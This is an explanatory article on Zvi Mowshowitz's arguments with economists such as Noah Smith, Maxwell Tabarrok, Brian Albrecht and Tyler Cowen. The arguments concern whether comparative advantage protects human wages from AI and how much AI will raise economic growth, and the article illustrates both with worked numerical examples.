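# Zvi Mowshowitz on economists' arguments about AI, jobs and growth

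## Mowshowitz, his newsletter and the economics in dispute

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes Don't Worry About the Vase, a free newsletter on artificial intelligence. It usually has five posts a week, one of them a long survey of the week's AI news. His largest worry about AI is that people will lose control of it and perhaps not survive, and he considers jobs and growth less important. He still writes about them often, mostly to argue with economists, many of whom think standard theory gives good reason for calm about AI's effect on work and wages. Mowshowitz answers that the theory rests on assumptions that would not hold if AI became sufficiently capable.

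The weekly roundups are numbered, and the series had reached *AI #197* by December 3, 2026. *AI #165*, from late April 2026, has 33 sections, on subjects ranging from image generation to lawyers' trouble with invented citations. A recurring section, "They Took Our Jobs", collects the week's news and arguments about employment. It still appeared in *AI #193* on November 5, 2026.

The April installment is a fairly typical example of the jobs section. The investor Harry Stebbings had predicted that within five years between 500,000 and a million people would work as "AI agent operators", supervising software that carries out tasks on its own. Mowshowitz agreed that agents which need constant human help would assist workers more than replace them, but doubted that this would last. He also agreed with the policy analyst Dean Ball that AI companies might keep only a small part of the wealth their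 products create, because they compete with one another and have to pay for computing. A tax on those companies would then raise too little to fund a basic income, so Mowshowitz suggested a general tax on capital or consumption instead. He wrote only "That is not how money works" in response to Elon Musk's proposal of a "Universal High Income", which was supposed to cause no inflation because AI would produce goods faster than the money supply grew.

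Much of Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, consists of other people's statements followed by his replies. His stated policy is to condense quotations for length, usually without marking the change, and he warns that he writes too fast to check every fact. An economist's own text is therefore better evidence of what that economist believes.

### A quarrel within economics

Mowshowitz largely favors markets, though readers who know him only through these disputes might think otherwise. In *Dos Capital*, a post from around New Year 2026, he sides with the critics of Thomas Piketty, the French economist known for his work on the concentration of wealth, and calls Piketty's account of the past "centrally wrong". He does not regard unequal wealth as a problem in itself. He disputes the suggestion that a heavy wealth tax would do little harm in an automated economy because robots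 work equally hard at any tax rate. He gives the textbook reply that the tax would change incentives, so whoever directs the robots would direct them differently. He is also wary of regulators. After an experimental vaccine for pancreatic cancer showed lasting results in an early trial, he wrote in *AI #165* that he worried at least as much about the US drug regulator withholding it as about the vaccine failing.

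Mowshowitz disagrees with other supporters of free markets, such as Garry Tan, about whether markets would be enough if AI drove income from labor to zero. Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, had argued that open markets do far more good than redistribution. "Mostly free markets are mostly the best solutions to most problems," Mowshowitz wrote in *Dos Capital*, but he called Tan's response "maximally terrible" for this scenario. Prices would fall and quality would rise, as Tan expected, but people without enough capital would still starve. Markets feed most people today because most people can sell their work. Mowshowitz objects to applying the usual conclusion to a world where that may no longer be true.

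### The two claims

Mowshowitz mainly disputes two claims. The first is that comparative advantage, a principle from the theory of trade, will keep people in paid work however good AI becomes. The claim's best-known advocate in this debate is Noah Smith, who trained as an economist and writes the newsletter Noahpinion. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) used the principle to argue against AI developers who were confident that their technology would put a great many people out of work. When he republished the essay two years later, he added that he had only said plentiful, high-paying jobs were possible, and that readers had wrongly thought he was calling them certain.

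Hendrickson (2026) puts it more firmly in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, arguing that no one should fear a future in which machines do everything. He says the fear comes from misunderstanding how prices work. People notice that machines will be better at every task and wrongly conclude that machines will perform every task. Econlib, an economics website, traces the point to David Ricardo, who formalized it in 1817. Its article is more guarded about particular occupations, conceding that where a job is nothing more than a collection of tasks that AI can do, the worker "is in trouble".

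The other claim concerns growth. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to raise growth only modestly. He explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans* (2025) why he does not expect explosive growth, meaning growth of the whole economy many times faster than in the past century. Writers often put the threshold at 30% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

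Someone could hold either claim without the other, but they support each other. If people are the constraint on AI, as in the title of Cowen's interview, then human work is the scarce input to production, and scarce inputs command a good price. An AI that no longer needed people at any step would remove both that obstacle to growth and that reason to pay wages.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

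A hypothetical example, not taken from Mowshowitz, illustrates the principle. An hour of compute, the computing capacity that AI runs on, produces either 100 units of research, which sell for $1 each, or 20 sets of accounts. An hour of a person's work produces either 1 unit of research or 2 sets of accounts.

| | Research per hour | Sets of accounts per hour | Research given up for each set of accounts |
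|---|---|---|---|
| AI, one hour of compute | 100 units | 20 | 5 units, worth $5 |
| Person, one hour of work | 1 unit | 2 | half a unit, worth $0.50 |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both tasks because it produces 100 times as much research and 10 times as many accounts in an hour. The last column gives the opportunity cost of a set of accounts, which is the research each producer gives up to prepare it. That is 5 units for the AI and half a unit for the person. The producer with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage, so the person has it in accounts, despite being slower at them.

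Suppose a firm needs 20 sets of accounts. An AI could prepare them in an hour of compute, but the firm would lose the $100 of research that hour would have produced. A person needs ten hours for the same work, so the firm gains by hiring the person at any wage below $10 an hour. The person could earn only $1 an hour by selling research, so any wage between $1 and $10 leaves both better off. If firms compete for scarce workers, the wage will settle near the top of that range.

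Improvements in the AI can raise or lower the wage. If the AI doubles its research output to 200 units an hour, and the price of research and everything else stay the same, doing a set of accounts now means giving up 10 units of research. The most a firm would pay the person then rises to $20 an hour. It is counterintuitive that a better AI can make the human accountant more valuable, and this is a large part of the theory's appeal.

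But if the AI instead improves at accounts, from 20 sets an hour to 200, it gives up half a unit of research for each set, just as the person does, and the ceiling on the wage drops to $1. The AI is then 100 times as productive as the person in both tasks, so an hour of compute can replace 100 hours of human work in either. Economists call such inputs perfect substitutes, because one can replace the other at the same fixed rate in every task. The person has no comparative advantage left and earns a hundredth of what an hour of compute is worth.

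The theory of comparative advantage can determine who should do which job, and it shows that trade is better than no trade, but it puts no lower limit on wages. A person with a comparative advantage in accounting could work as an accountant and still earn too little to live on.

The $10 also depends on a fixed supply of compute. The firm pays that much only because the hour of compute it saves has another use worth $100 and the firm has no cheaper way to get one more hour. If it could get compute for far less than $100 an hour, it would buy more, give the accounts to the AI as well, and offer the person correspondingly less. Much of the argument between Mowshowitz and Smith is about whether compute, or something else that AI needs and people do not, will stay scarce enough to hold wages up.

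Mowshowitz accepts this arithmetic. In *Dos Capital*, he complains that people keep assuming humans will be useful enough "for comparative advantage to rescue us", and find it hard to imagine a worker who adds nothing once the cost of employing him is counted. Hendrickson's correction is sound against anyone who argues from absolute advantage alone, but it doesn't answer someone who accepts comparative advantage and doubts that it guarantees an adequate wage.

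The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and land. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* prompted *Dos Capital*, argue that once machines can fully replace labor, the owners' share "will rise to 1", which would reduce the labor share to zero.

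Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technical progress. Economists estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of additional labor and capital from output growth, weighting each input's growth by its share of income. For example, suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%, and labor receives 60% of income and capital 40%. Labor then contributes 0.6 percentage points of growth and capital 1.2, which leaves 1.2 points of TFP growth.

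### "Normal technology" and the missing explainers

Both claims treat AI as a technology that the economy will absorb roughly as it absorbed earlier ones. The phrase "AI as normal technology", popularized by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, covers two ideas, which Mowshowitz separates in *AI #165* using a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar. The first is that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity or plumbing. The second is that AI is a different kind of thing but will still have normal effects, because laws, habits and institutions will slow it down as they slow everything else. Mowshowitz thinks AI's capabilities have already refuted the first idea. He also rejects the second, but he considers it an open question and would be "very happy to be wrong", since he thinks people in such a world would mostly survive and live rather well.

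This explains why he often attacks an economist's premise and then, a few lines later, argues as though it were true, which can confuse a new reader. His treatment of the economist Alex Imas in the same roundup is typical. Imas expects "relational" work, in which the customer specifically wants a human being, to make up for the jobs that AI takes, because human presence will remain scarce. Mowshowitz first objects that this assumes, without argument, that AI is like earlier technologies. He then accepts the premise for the sake of argument and objects that scarcity creates no jobs unless enough people with money want the scarce thing, and that demand for such services before AI was, by Imas's own measurements, about zero. The point about demand is good economics, but "about zero" is a strong reading, and Mowshowitz gives no figures for it there.

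*Dos Capital* opens with Mowshowitz's plan to write "unified explainer posts" in the first quarter of 2026 on the standard economic debates about possible AI futures. He thought the debates kept covering the same ground, and that economists kept assuming anyone who disagreed had failed to grasp elementary principles. He also thought that the assumptions the arguments depended on often went unstated, and that some were false or absurd. The explainers would take time, he wrote, so for the moment he would answer only Trammell and Patel.

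Searches in early December 2026 turned up no such posts. The pace of the news may be part of the reason, since he reported in *AI #197* that he had gone back to working seven days a week and was still behind. Readers therefore have to piece together his economics from the roundups and his replies to particular people, and many of the sentences they find are conditional. Most of *Dos Capital*, for example, after a long opening attack on its premises, describes what would follow in a world that he does not believe could exist.

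## The dispute over comparative advantage: Noah Smith and Maxwell Tabarrok

Noah Smith published *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on March 17, 2024. He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than any human, but argues that most people could still have good jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. His reason is that the world has only so much compute at any moment, which may limit the amount of AI without limiting people. AI uses compute every time it runs, while human brains and muscles use none.

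In Smith's main example, one gigaflop of compute could produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour medical appointment, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the compute goes to engineering and the human keeps the appointment. Human work might also pay very well. If AI raised output per person to $10 million a year, Smith writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a visit to the doctor.

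Smith raised the main objection himself. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save them, because they needed stables in cities and people to look after them, and motor vehicles were a more profitable use of the same land and effort. People and AI both need energy. If energy were the only limit on compute, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. Smith gave two reasons to doubt this would happen. Chips are hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy, and according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also expected most governments to step in before people starved.

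### Mowshowitz's first reply

Mowshowitz answered within days in *AI #56*. He called the principle standard economics but objected to the assumption about supply. He argued that Carol still has work even if Alice is better at everything because nobody can make more Alices, whereas companies can make more chips.

In Smith's example, the doctor keeps the appointment only if a gigaflop sells for nearly $2,000. Mowshowitz put the actual price at about $0.03. The comparison is loose, because Smith was using round numbers in a toy example and a real AI doctor would need far more than a gigaflop. The price of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, is a better guide. Mowshowitz gave it as $60 for a million tokens of output. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so an hour of continuous speech, about 9,000 words, is 12,000 tokens and would have cost 72 cents. GPT-4 could not replace a doctor.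 But Smith's AI doctor provides $800 more value than the human, so patients would choose the human only if the AI cost at least $800 more, which is over a thousand times those 72 cents.

Mowshowitz pointed out that if compute were that expensive, most people could not afford a phone or a computer. He also doubted that the price could stay so high, because chips and algorithms improve every year and, in this scenario, very capable AIs would be working on both. He accepted Smith's outcome as a theoretical "corner case" but called it absurd as a baseline expectation. He thought the economists were essentially right about the short term.

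Smith added an update to his essay for readers who told him that compute would become very cheap. He wrote that no amount of abundance would matter, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and so the opportunity cost of using AI for minor tasks keeps rising. He is right that this cost never reaches zero, since compute always has some other use, but it need not stay high. When demand pushes the price of compute above the cost of building more, companies build more, and the price falls back toward that cost. The price can stay far above it only if something prevents companies from building, so Smith's argument still depends on the limit on compute that he began with.

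### Agreement in principle, and two kinds of cap

Smith complained on Twitter that the reply's tone was too aggressive. Mowshowitz reported the complaint in *AI #57* the following week and disagreed with it. By then Smith had told the New York Times by email that the future of human work depended on whether AI was allowed to consume all the available energy. He wrote that to protect jobs, the government needed only "ONE regulation", a limit on the fraction of energy that could go to data centers. Mowshowitz replied that the two were "centrally in agreement then, at least on principle".

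The software entrepreneur Steve Newman got a fuller statement from Smith that same month in emails he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why anyone who wanted to maximize output would feed and house human workers when the same land, materials and electricity could produce more compute. Smith said this depended on technology. He accepted Newman's summary that people would be fine if nature or governments limited AI, or if governments redistributed wealth, but that otherwise a great many people could become destitute. He added that this outcome would also require AI to replace every human skill. Newman also argued that if the newest kind of chip factory became too expensive, companies would keep building the previous kind. Smith replied "Yep", which weakens his use of Rock's Law.

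By the end of March 2024, Smith and his critics mostly agreed on the theory, but they still disagreed about whether compute would stay scarce and what to do if it didn't.

Mowshowitz argued in *AI #57* that Smith's solution would require raising the price of compute by orders of magnitude and keeping it there worldwide. Authorities would have to control all useful compute to ration it, and many things people already use would become far more expensive. He preferred to limit the size of training runs for the most capable models, so that nobody builds an AI able to replace everyone. People could still use existing AI cheaply. Unlike rationing, a training limit would also address his larger fear of losing control of AI. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who accepted Smith's economic reasoning but said it would take a different regulation to stop superintelligent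 AIs from "just illegally killing you".

Mowshowitz's comparison is a little unfair, because Smith proposed capping AI's energy use, which can help people even if compute stays cheap. A cap leaves energy for people to buy and keeps energy prices down, so they can live on a lower wage. But it is a poor way to keep wages high. Nvidia had just announced chips that it said were 25 times as power-efficient as the previous generation when grouped in large clusters. With such chips, the same energy allowance would run 25 times as much compute, so governments would have to keep tightening the cap.

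A limit on training has a similar weakness, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a smaller run. It would still be easier to enforce while frontier training requires very large sites, because inspectors could focus on a few companies. The main drawback is losing whatever benefits more capable models might have brought, which readers who share Mowshowitz's fears will accept but others may not.

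When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he called for some legal limit on data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders was advocating. He wrote that the economic danger is less that AI will take people's jobs than that it will take the land and energy they need. In 2024 he had left open whether governments would need to act at all. Some readers had indeed wrongly thought he was saying the good outcome was certain, rather than possible, but in the original essay he had also called it "perhaps even likely" and told technologists to worry less about human obsolescence. Mowshowitz had accepted that the outcome was possible but objected to that reassurance.

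### The accounts example with more compute

In the earlier accounts example, a person could earn up to $10 an hour because an hour of compute was worth $100 and nobody could get more of it. If companies could instead supply as much compute as anyone wanted at $2 an hour, competition would bring the price of a set of accounts down to $0.10, since an hour of compute produces 20 sets. The person would still prepare two sets an hour but would earn only $0.20 an hour.

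| | Fixed supply, compute worth $100 an hour | Expandable supply at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of research | $1 | $0.02 |
| Price of a set of accounts | $5 | $0.10 |
| Person's hourly pay for research | $1 | $0.02 |
| Person's hourly pay for accounts | up to $10 | $0.20 |

Comparative advantage still applies in the right-hand column. The person earns ten times as much from accounts as from research, and so should still choose accounts. But an hour of the person's accounting replaces a tenth of an hour of compute, so it can earn at most a tenth of what an hour of compute costs.

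The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a general version of this result. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he models an economy in which compute can do all valuable work. He finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce what a person does, and that labor's share of income converges to zero. These findings seem to favor Mowshowitz, but Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than before AGI "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources".

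The accounts example helps explain that condition. Hourly pay has dropped from $10 to $0.20, but the price of everything the AI makes has dropped in the same proportion, so $0.20 now buys the ten units of research or two sets of accounts that $10 bought before. If food and housing prices fell as much, the person would be no worse off. But food and housing need land and energy, and AI needs those too. If a day's food and shelter still cost $20, the person would have to work 100 hours to pay for them.

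Smith and Mowshowitz also drew on the same formal model, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model, wages can keep rising while people still have tasks that machines can't do, but collapse if automation becomes complete. In *AI #56*, Mowshowitz said he had been saying this for a long time. Smith stressed that wages in the model do not fall to zero.

### Tabarrok and the value of labor

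Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, made a more historical argument in January 2025 in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He says workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks of 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, leaving people money to spend on other things, and it gave the remaining workers better tools. Tabarrok recognizes that AGI would be different from a machine that does one job, but he replies that workers have already faced something similar. As populations grew and transport improved, people of below-average ability came to compete with millions who were better than they were at everything. Their incomes still rose, because the more able workers could not do every job at once.

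This history doesn't settle the question, because those able competitors were also human. They could not go on working for less than it costs to keep a person alive, whereas an AI could.

Mowshowitz responded in *AI #99* to a short version of the argument that Tabarrok had posted online. He liked it and called it valid within its bounds. He agreed that human labor would keep some value, at least for a good number of people. But he saw no reason to expect that value to be much above zero, and wages also have to cover the cost of keeping a worker alive. He quoted a forecast by the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, that in 10 to 20 years nonphysical work might cost at most £0.08 an hour for a chip, £0.02 for a solar panel, and the rent on a fifth of a square meter of arid land. Mowshowitz gave no workings for the forecast, but no one could live on such a wage. He added that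 people could still live well if they kept control of AI and shared the wealth.

Tabarrok and Mowshowitz do not contradict each other on this point, since a person's labor can be worth something but less than their food. Even Econlib, which defends the economists' view, accepts that cheap enough compute would lower the minimum to which human wages could fall.

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, modeled how this could happen in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He uses a standard production function:

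Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. AGI can do any job, so each new AI adds to L, while W is fixed.

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, which are illustrative values and not Barnett's. If AI multiplies the labor supply by a thousand and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half, and technology twice as good would restore it. Wages therefore depend on whether capital and technology grow enough to offset the growth in the number of AIs.

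Barnett thinks technology could win that race for many years, but not forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These guesses cover only wages, and people might also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

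### Are people like horses?

In his February 2025 follow-up, *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok gives three main reasons why people would do better than horses did.

One is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Tabarrok says an engine was about 100 times as good as a horse at everything, but AI might be worth a thousand software engineers and only two economists. People can therefore specialize, and more AI lets them produce more. He acknowledges that wages could still fall if the price of what they produce drops faster than their output rises. That happens in the accounts example, where the AI is 100 times as good at research and only ten times as good at accounts. If it were 100 times as good at both, the person would earn $0.02 an hour with compute at $2. Imperfect substitution raises that to $0.20, which is still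 far too little to live on.

His claim about horses is also doubtful. Unlike an engine, a horse can feed itself on grass, find its way home and produce more horses.

Tabarrok also expects technology and capital to make people more productive, as tractors did for farmers. Horses couldn't drive tractors, but they did benefit from other technology for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how canals and other inventions made horses many times more productive, and how they found new work after trains took over some of their old tasks. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht 2026) reports that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Engines eventually became able to do the whole job, and by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained.

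The same could happen to people if AI can use the new tools as well as they can. Suppose better software lets both the AI and the person prepare twice as many sets of accounts in an hour. The price of a set halves, so the person's pay is still $0.20. Pay would rise only if the software helped the person more than it helped the AI.

Tabarrok's remaining reason is that people will own the AIs and spend much of their new wealth on things that other people make or do. This is his best argument, because it works even if machines are more efficient than people, as long as customers want something a machine can't supply. He says his argument is not a mathematical deduction and that higher wages "are not always and everywhere guaranteed". Robots that are fairly expensive and about as intelligent as people would worry him most, since they would take many jobs without making society much richer.

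### Where the saved money goes

The economist Brian Albrecht makes the strongest case for the economists' side. In *You are not a horse*, he argues that people have to spend the money they save when AI makes something cheaper, and that human work disappears only if nothing they buy involves a person at any stage of production. So far, such savings have tended to go to work done by people. As factory goods became cheaper, Americans spent more on healthcare, education and restaurants, and services now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Services also pay workers a larger share of their revenue than manufacturing does. Albrecht cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts in spending to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If that continues, a society enriched by AI will want more human services even though AI's products are cheap.

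Albrecht takes seriously an objection from Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing new products that compete with human services for spending. Trammell compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink once had half of the soda market and fell below 20% as new drinks appeared. Albrecht replies that AI would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. Even if AI took over 85% of the economy, and only 30% of spending on the rest went to human labor, workers would receive 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of the total. He calls this the lowest possible figure, but it depends on the 85% and the 30%, which he chose for illustration.

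Albrecht also sets his opponents a very high bar by defining the horse outcome as demand for human labor falling to zero. Horses themselves would not meet that definition, since about 3 million were still on American farms in 1960. Mowshowitz predicts that pay could fall below the cost of living, which could happen long before demand reached zero. Albrecht concedes the logical point Mowshowitz relies on most, that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labor, any cost advantage would lead firms to use AI for everything. But he doubts that AI will become a perfect substitute. The theory of comparative advantage can't resolve this disagreement about what AI will be able to do and what customers will want, or the dispute with Smith about how cheap and plentiful compute will become.

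Albrecht is right that a smaller share of income need not mean lower pay if the economy grows enough. If labor's share fell from 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to become about 13 times as large for workers as a group to earn what they earned before. At 2% growth a year that would take about 130 years, and at 30% it would take about ten.

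## The dispute over growth: Tyler Cowen and the low estimates

If workers receive a shrinking share of income, their pay depends on how fast the economy grows. Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year, taking US growth from roughly 2% to 2.5%. He gave that estimate to Patel in an interview recorded in late 2024, and Mowshowitz replied at length in January 2025. A month later, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen listed his reasons and called the half point "very much a guess". He has kept to it since. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarizes a keynote speech that gives the same figures.

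Raising annual growth by half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%, would let an economy reach in 40 years the size it would otherwise reach in 50. Cowen told Patel that the extra growth would "transform the entire world", although people would hardly notice it in any one year. In the keynote he also called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, since a larger economy can carry more public debt.

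### Cost disease

Cowen's first reason is cost disease, an idea from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with wages in industries that have become far more productive, so concerts become relatively expensive. The same happens to other services whose productivity rises slowly, and they take up a growing share of spending. By Cowen's rough figures in the interview, government consumption is about 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. With nonprofits added, he estimates that the slow sectors make up half the economy. He offers university Faculty Senate meetings as evidence of this slowness, and he thinks organizations that fail to use AI might take 30 years to disappear.

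A made-up example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose half the economy grows at 2% a year and AI makes the other half grow at 10%. Suppose also that each time the fast half doubles its output relative to the slow half, its prices fall so far that spending on it halves relative to spending on the slow half.

| Years from the start | Fast half's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
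|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0% |
| about 9 | 33% | 4.7% |
| about 18 | 20% | 3.6% |
| about 36 | 6% | 2.5% |

Cost disease pulls overall growth back toward the slow half's rate, but growth takes 36 years to fall to Cowen's 2.5%. For overall growth to start at 2.5%, the fast half would have to grow at just 3%. Cowen therefore needs another reason to expect AI to do so little even in the industries that adopt it quickly.

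Mowshowitz had answered the cost-disease argument in *AI #57*, in March 2024. He accepted that when some goods become cheap, people value them less and other things cost more. But he blamed the slow growth since the 1970s on other causes: society had made little use of new technologies, had "chosen to cripple our civilization in various ways", and had undercounted the benefits of the information age. He didn't see how any of this was relevant to what AI would do, especially full AGI. He dismissed the argument too quickly, because cost disease would operate whatever caused the earlier slowdown.

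Patel had a better answer, which was that barbers' wages rise with everyone else's because the number of workers is limited, and AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Coey (2025) adds that when one industry is much more productive than another, people have a strong incentive to find substitutes for the more expensive industry's products. For example, most people who hear a string quartet today hear a recording. Coey admits that substitution has limits, since code can hardly replace a house.

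Cowen replied to Patel that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. When one input becomes abundant, the others limit production more, and adding more of the abundant one is worth less.

### Human bottlenecks

Cowen's estimate is low mainly because of these other inputs. He writes that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US drug regulator would still approve them at its own pace. He also uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the quality of the whole. If AI does nine of ten steps perfectly and a person does the tenth moderately well, the result is only moderately good, and a better AI would not improve it. The limit goes away if AI can do the tenth step too, so the model fits AI working alongside people much better than AI replacing them.

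In the interview, Cowen's examples were mostly political and institutional. He said that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the knowledge needed to provide it is not scarce. He expected many people to oppose AI simply because they had prepared their children for a different world, and he did not predict who would win.

Mowshowitz accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, meaning that Cowen treats the demand for intelligence as fixed, when people would find new uses for intelligence if it were cheaper. The name comes from the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. The label is a little unfair, because Cowen claims only that returns diminish. Cowen also named energy as a constraint. Mowshowitz agreed that it might be a real bottleneck, but replied that an economy would have to grow a great deal before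 running into it.

Mowshowitz also complained, more broadly, that Cowen's own expectations imply more growth than half a percentage point a year, provided society lets AI proceed at all. One of Cowen's examples shows how both could be right. Cowen told Patel that a drug that now takes 20 years might take 10. If every innovation arrived ten years sooner, the economy would gain ten years of progress once, which spread over 40 years is almost exactly half a point a year. But if researchers who finish in half the time then start another project, the pace of discovery doubles permanently. Cowen's estimate fits the first case and is probably too low for the second.

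### Would more minds raise growth?

Patel pressed Cowen with a simpler comparison, that advanced AI would be like adding billions of capable people. In a model by the Stanford economist Charles ("Chad") Jones, the number of people looking for ideas drives growth. Cowen said the model relied too much on one factor. He argued that the world's effective population had grown enormously while many fields had become less innovative. He said Renaissance Florence, with about 60,000 people, produced extraordinary art because so much went right at the top. He wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, though he agreed that shrinking it to a tenth would be disastrous.

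A simplified version of Jones's model makes the disagreement easier to follow:

g = c × R / A³

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. With the illustrative exponent of 3, keeping the same growth rate after technology doubles takes eight times as many researchers, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

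If R doubles once, growth doubles immediately, then falls back to its old rate as ideas become harder to find, leaving technology 26% higher than it would have been. So Cowen's doubt about a single doubling is less strange than it sounds, even within the model he rejects. But if R doubles every year, technology can keep growing by 26% a year. Human populations can't double every year, though the number of AI researchers might, for as long as companies can keep adding compute or making AI more efficient.

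Philip Trammell, who is not a skeptic about AI and growth, also thinks economists have relied too heavily on this model. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, he points to an alternative in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter, in which innovators need a patent or a trade secret to recover their costs. The lack of such a temporary monopoly may then hold back growth more than a lack of researchers does, so automating research would help less.

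Cowen also argued that more intelligence does little for productivity, because people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. He thinks success depends on a rare combination of traits. Patel replied that AIs would have the other traits too, and Cowen agreed that they would be conscientious as well as smart. Wages are also a poor measure of what more inventors would do for everyone else, because an inventor's salary reflects only the part of an invention's value that the employer can capture.

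### The record of 2% growth

Cowen thinks the steadiness of growth should make anyone cautious. North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet its growth was far from 2% in remarkably few of those years. He admits he can't explain this, and advises others who can't either not to be confident in a very different forecast.

Mowshowitz looks at a longer period. In *AI #57* he wrote that the evolution of humans, the development of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution form a pattern which "extrapolates to reach infinity in finite time". If growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 30 years, the next 15, the next seven and a half, and so on, the total never exceeds 60 years, however many doublings there are. No real economy could follow such a curve to its end, and Mowshowitz acknowledges physical limits.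 But the longer record shows that growth rates have changed greatly before, and the record since 1600 can't rule out such changes.

Patel's example was China, which grew at about 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that China had started from an income of around $200 a head. That is a good reply on technology, because China could copy what richer countries had already invented. It is weaker as a defence of the claim that human bottlenecks limit growth, because China's factories, offices and officials all had to change at that speed.

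Cowen also appeals to markets and experts. Investors who expected very rapid growth would want to borrow against their future wealth, which would push up interest rates, but he saw only normal prices. Mowshowitz doesn't accept that markets are efficient enough to settle the question. Cowen told Patel that he trusts AI researchers on how good AI will become and specialists in the spread of technology on how long adoption will take, which for electricity was arguably up to 40 years. These two judgments are hard to combine, because the specialists studied machines that people had to install and reorganize work around. If the AI researchers are right, AI could do some of that work itself.

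Mowshowitz could make sense of the interview only by supposing that AI would improve little beyond its current form, a scenario he calls "AI fizzle". Cowen rejects that reading at the end of his list, where he denies that any of it rests on pessimism about AI models. He describes his optimism about the technology as roughly the average of what people in the field tell him. In Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he said he would revise his estimate if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI. He expects the opposite, because it is hard to tell a 40-year-old employee to relearn an entire job.

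### The charge about assumptions

In *AI #57*, Mowshowitz complains that economists writing papers on AI ask whether some claim Y is true, adopt assumptions X that plainly imply Y, and work through the mathematics to reach it. People then report that the paper has shown Y, when it has shown only that Y follows from X. He considers the exercise useful as long as the economists make clear that they are assuming X.

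His example was *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, a paper by Derick Almeida, Wim Naudé and Tiago Sequeira on whether an economic growth explosion is imminent. It starts from a prediction that growth will stagnate as populations shrink and fewer people look for ideas. It then models three ways AI might help: making each researcher more productive, increasing the effective scale of the research workforce, or making innovation itself easier. In simulations based on US data, growth exploded only under "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values", and the economists concluded that an explosion was not imminent.

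A result like this is unsurprising given the simplified equation above, in which an AI that triples every researcher's output has the same effect as tripling R once. Growth jumps, then fades, and eventually approaches zero if the human population keeps shrinking. The outcome changes if AI can replace researchers, because R can then keep rising while the population falls. The paper mentions that possibility but places it in "the realm of science fiction".

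Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, called it a solid paper for anyone interested in AI that can never automate research. Karl Smith noted that the paper also left out the possibility that AI might make raising children cheaper, which would weaken the assumption of a shrinking population. Mowshowitz compared the dismissal of AGI to calling a trip to the moon science fiction in 1960.

The charge is mostly fair. The abstract states the conclusion without the assumption it depends on, and the passages Mowshowitz quotes say that AGI is remote without giving reasons. But the paper does disclose the assumption, and someone who thinks AGI is far off can reasonably conclude that an explosion isn't imminent.

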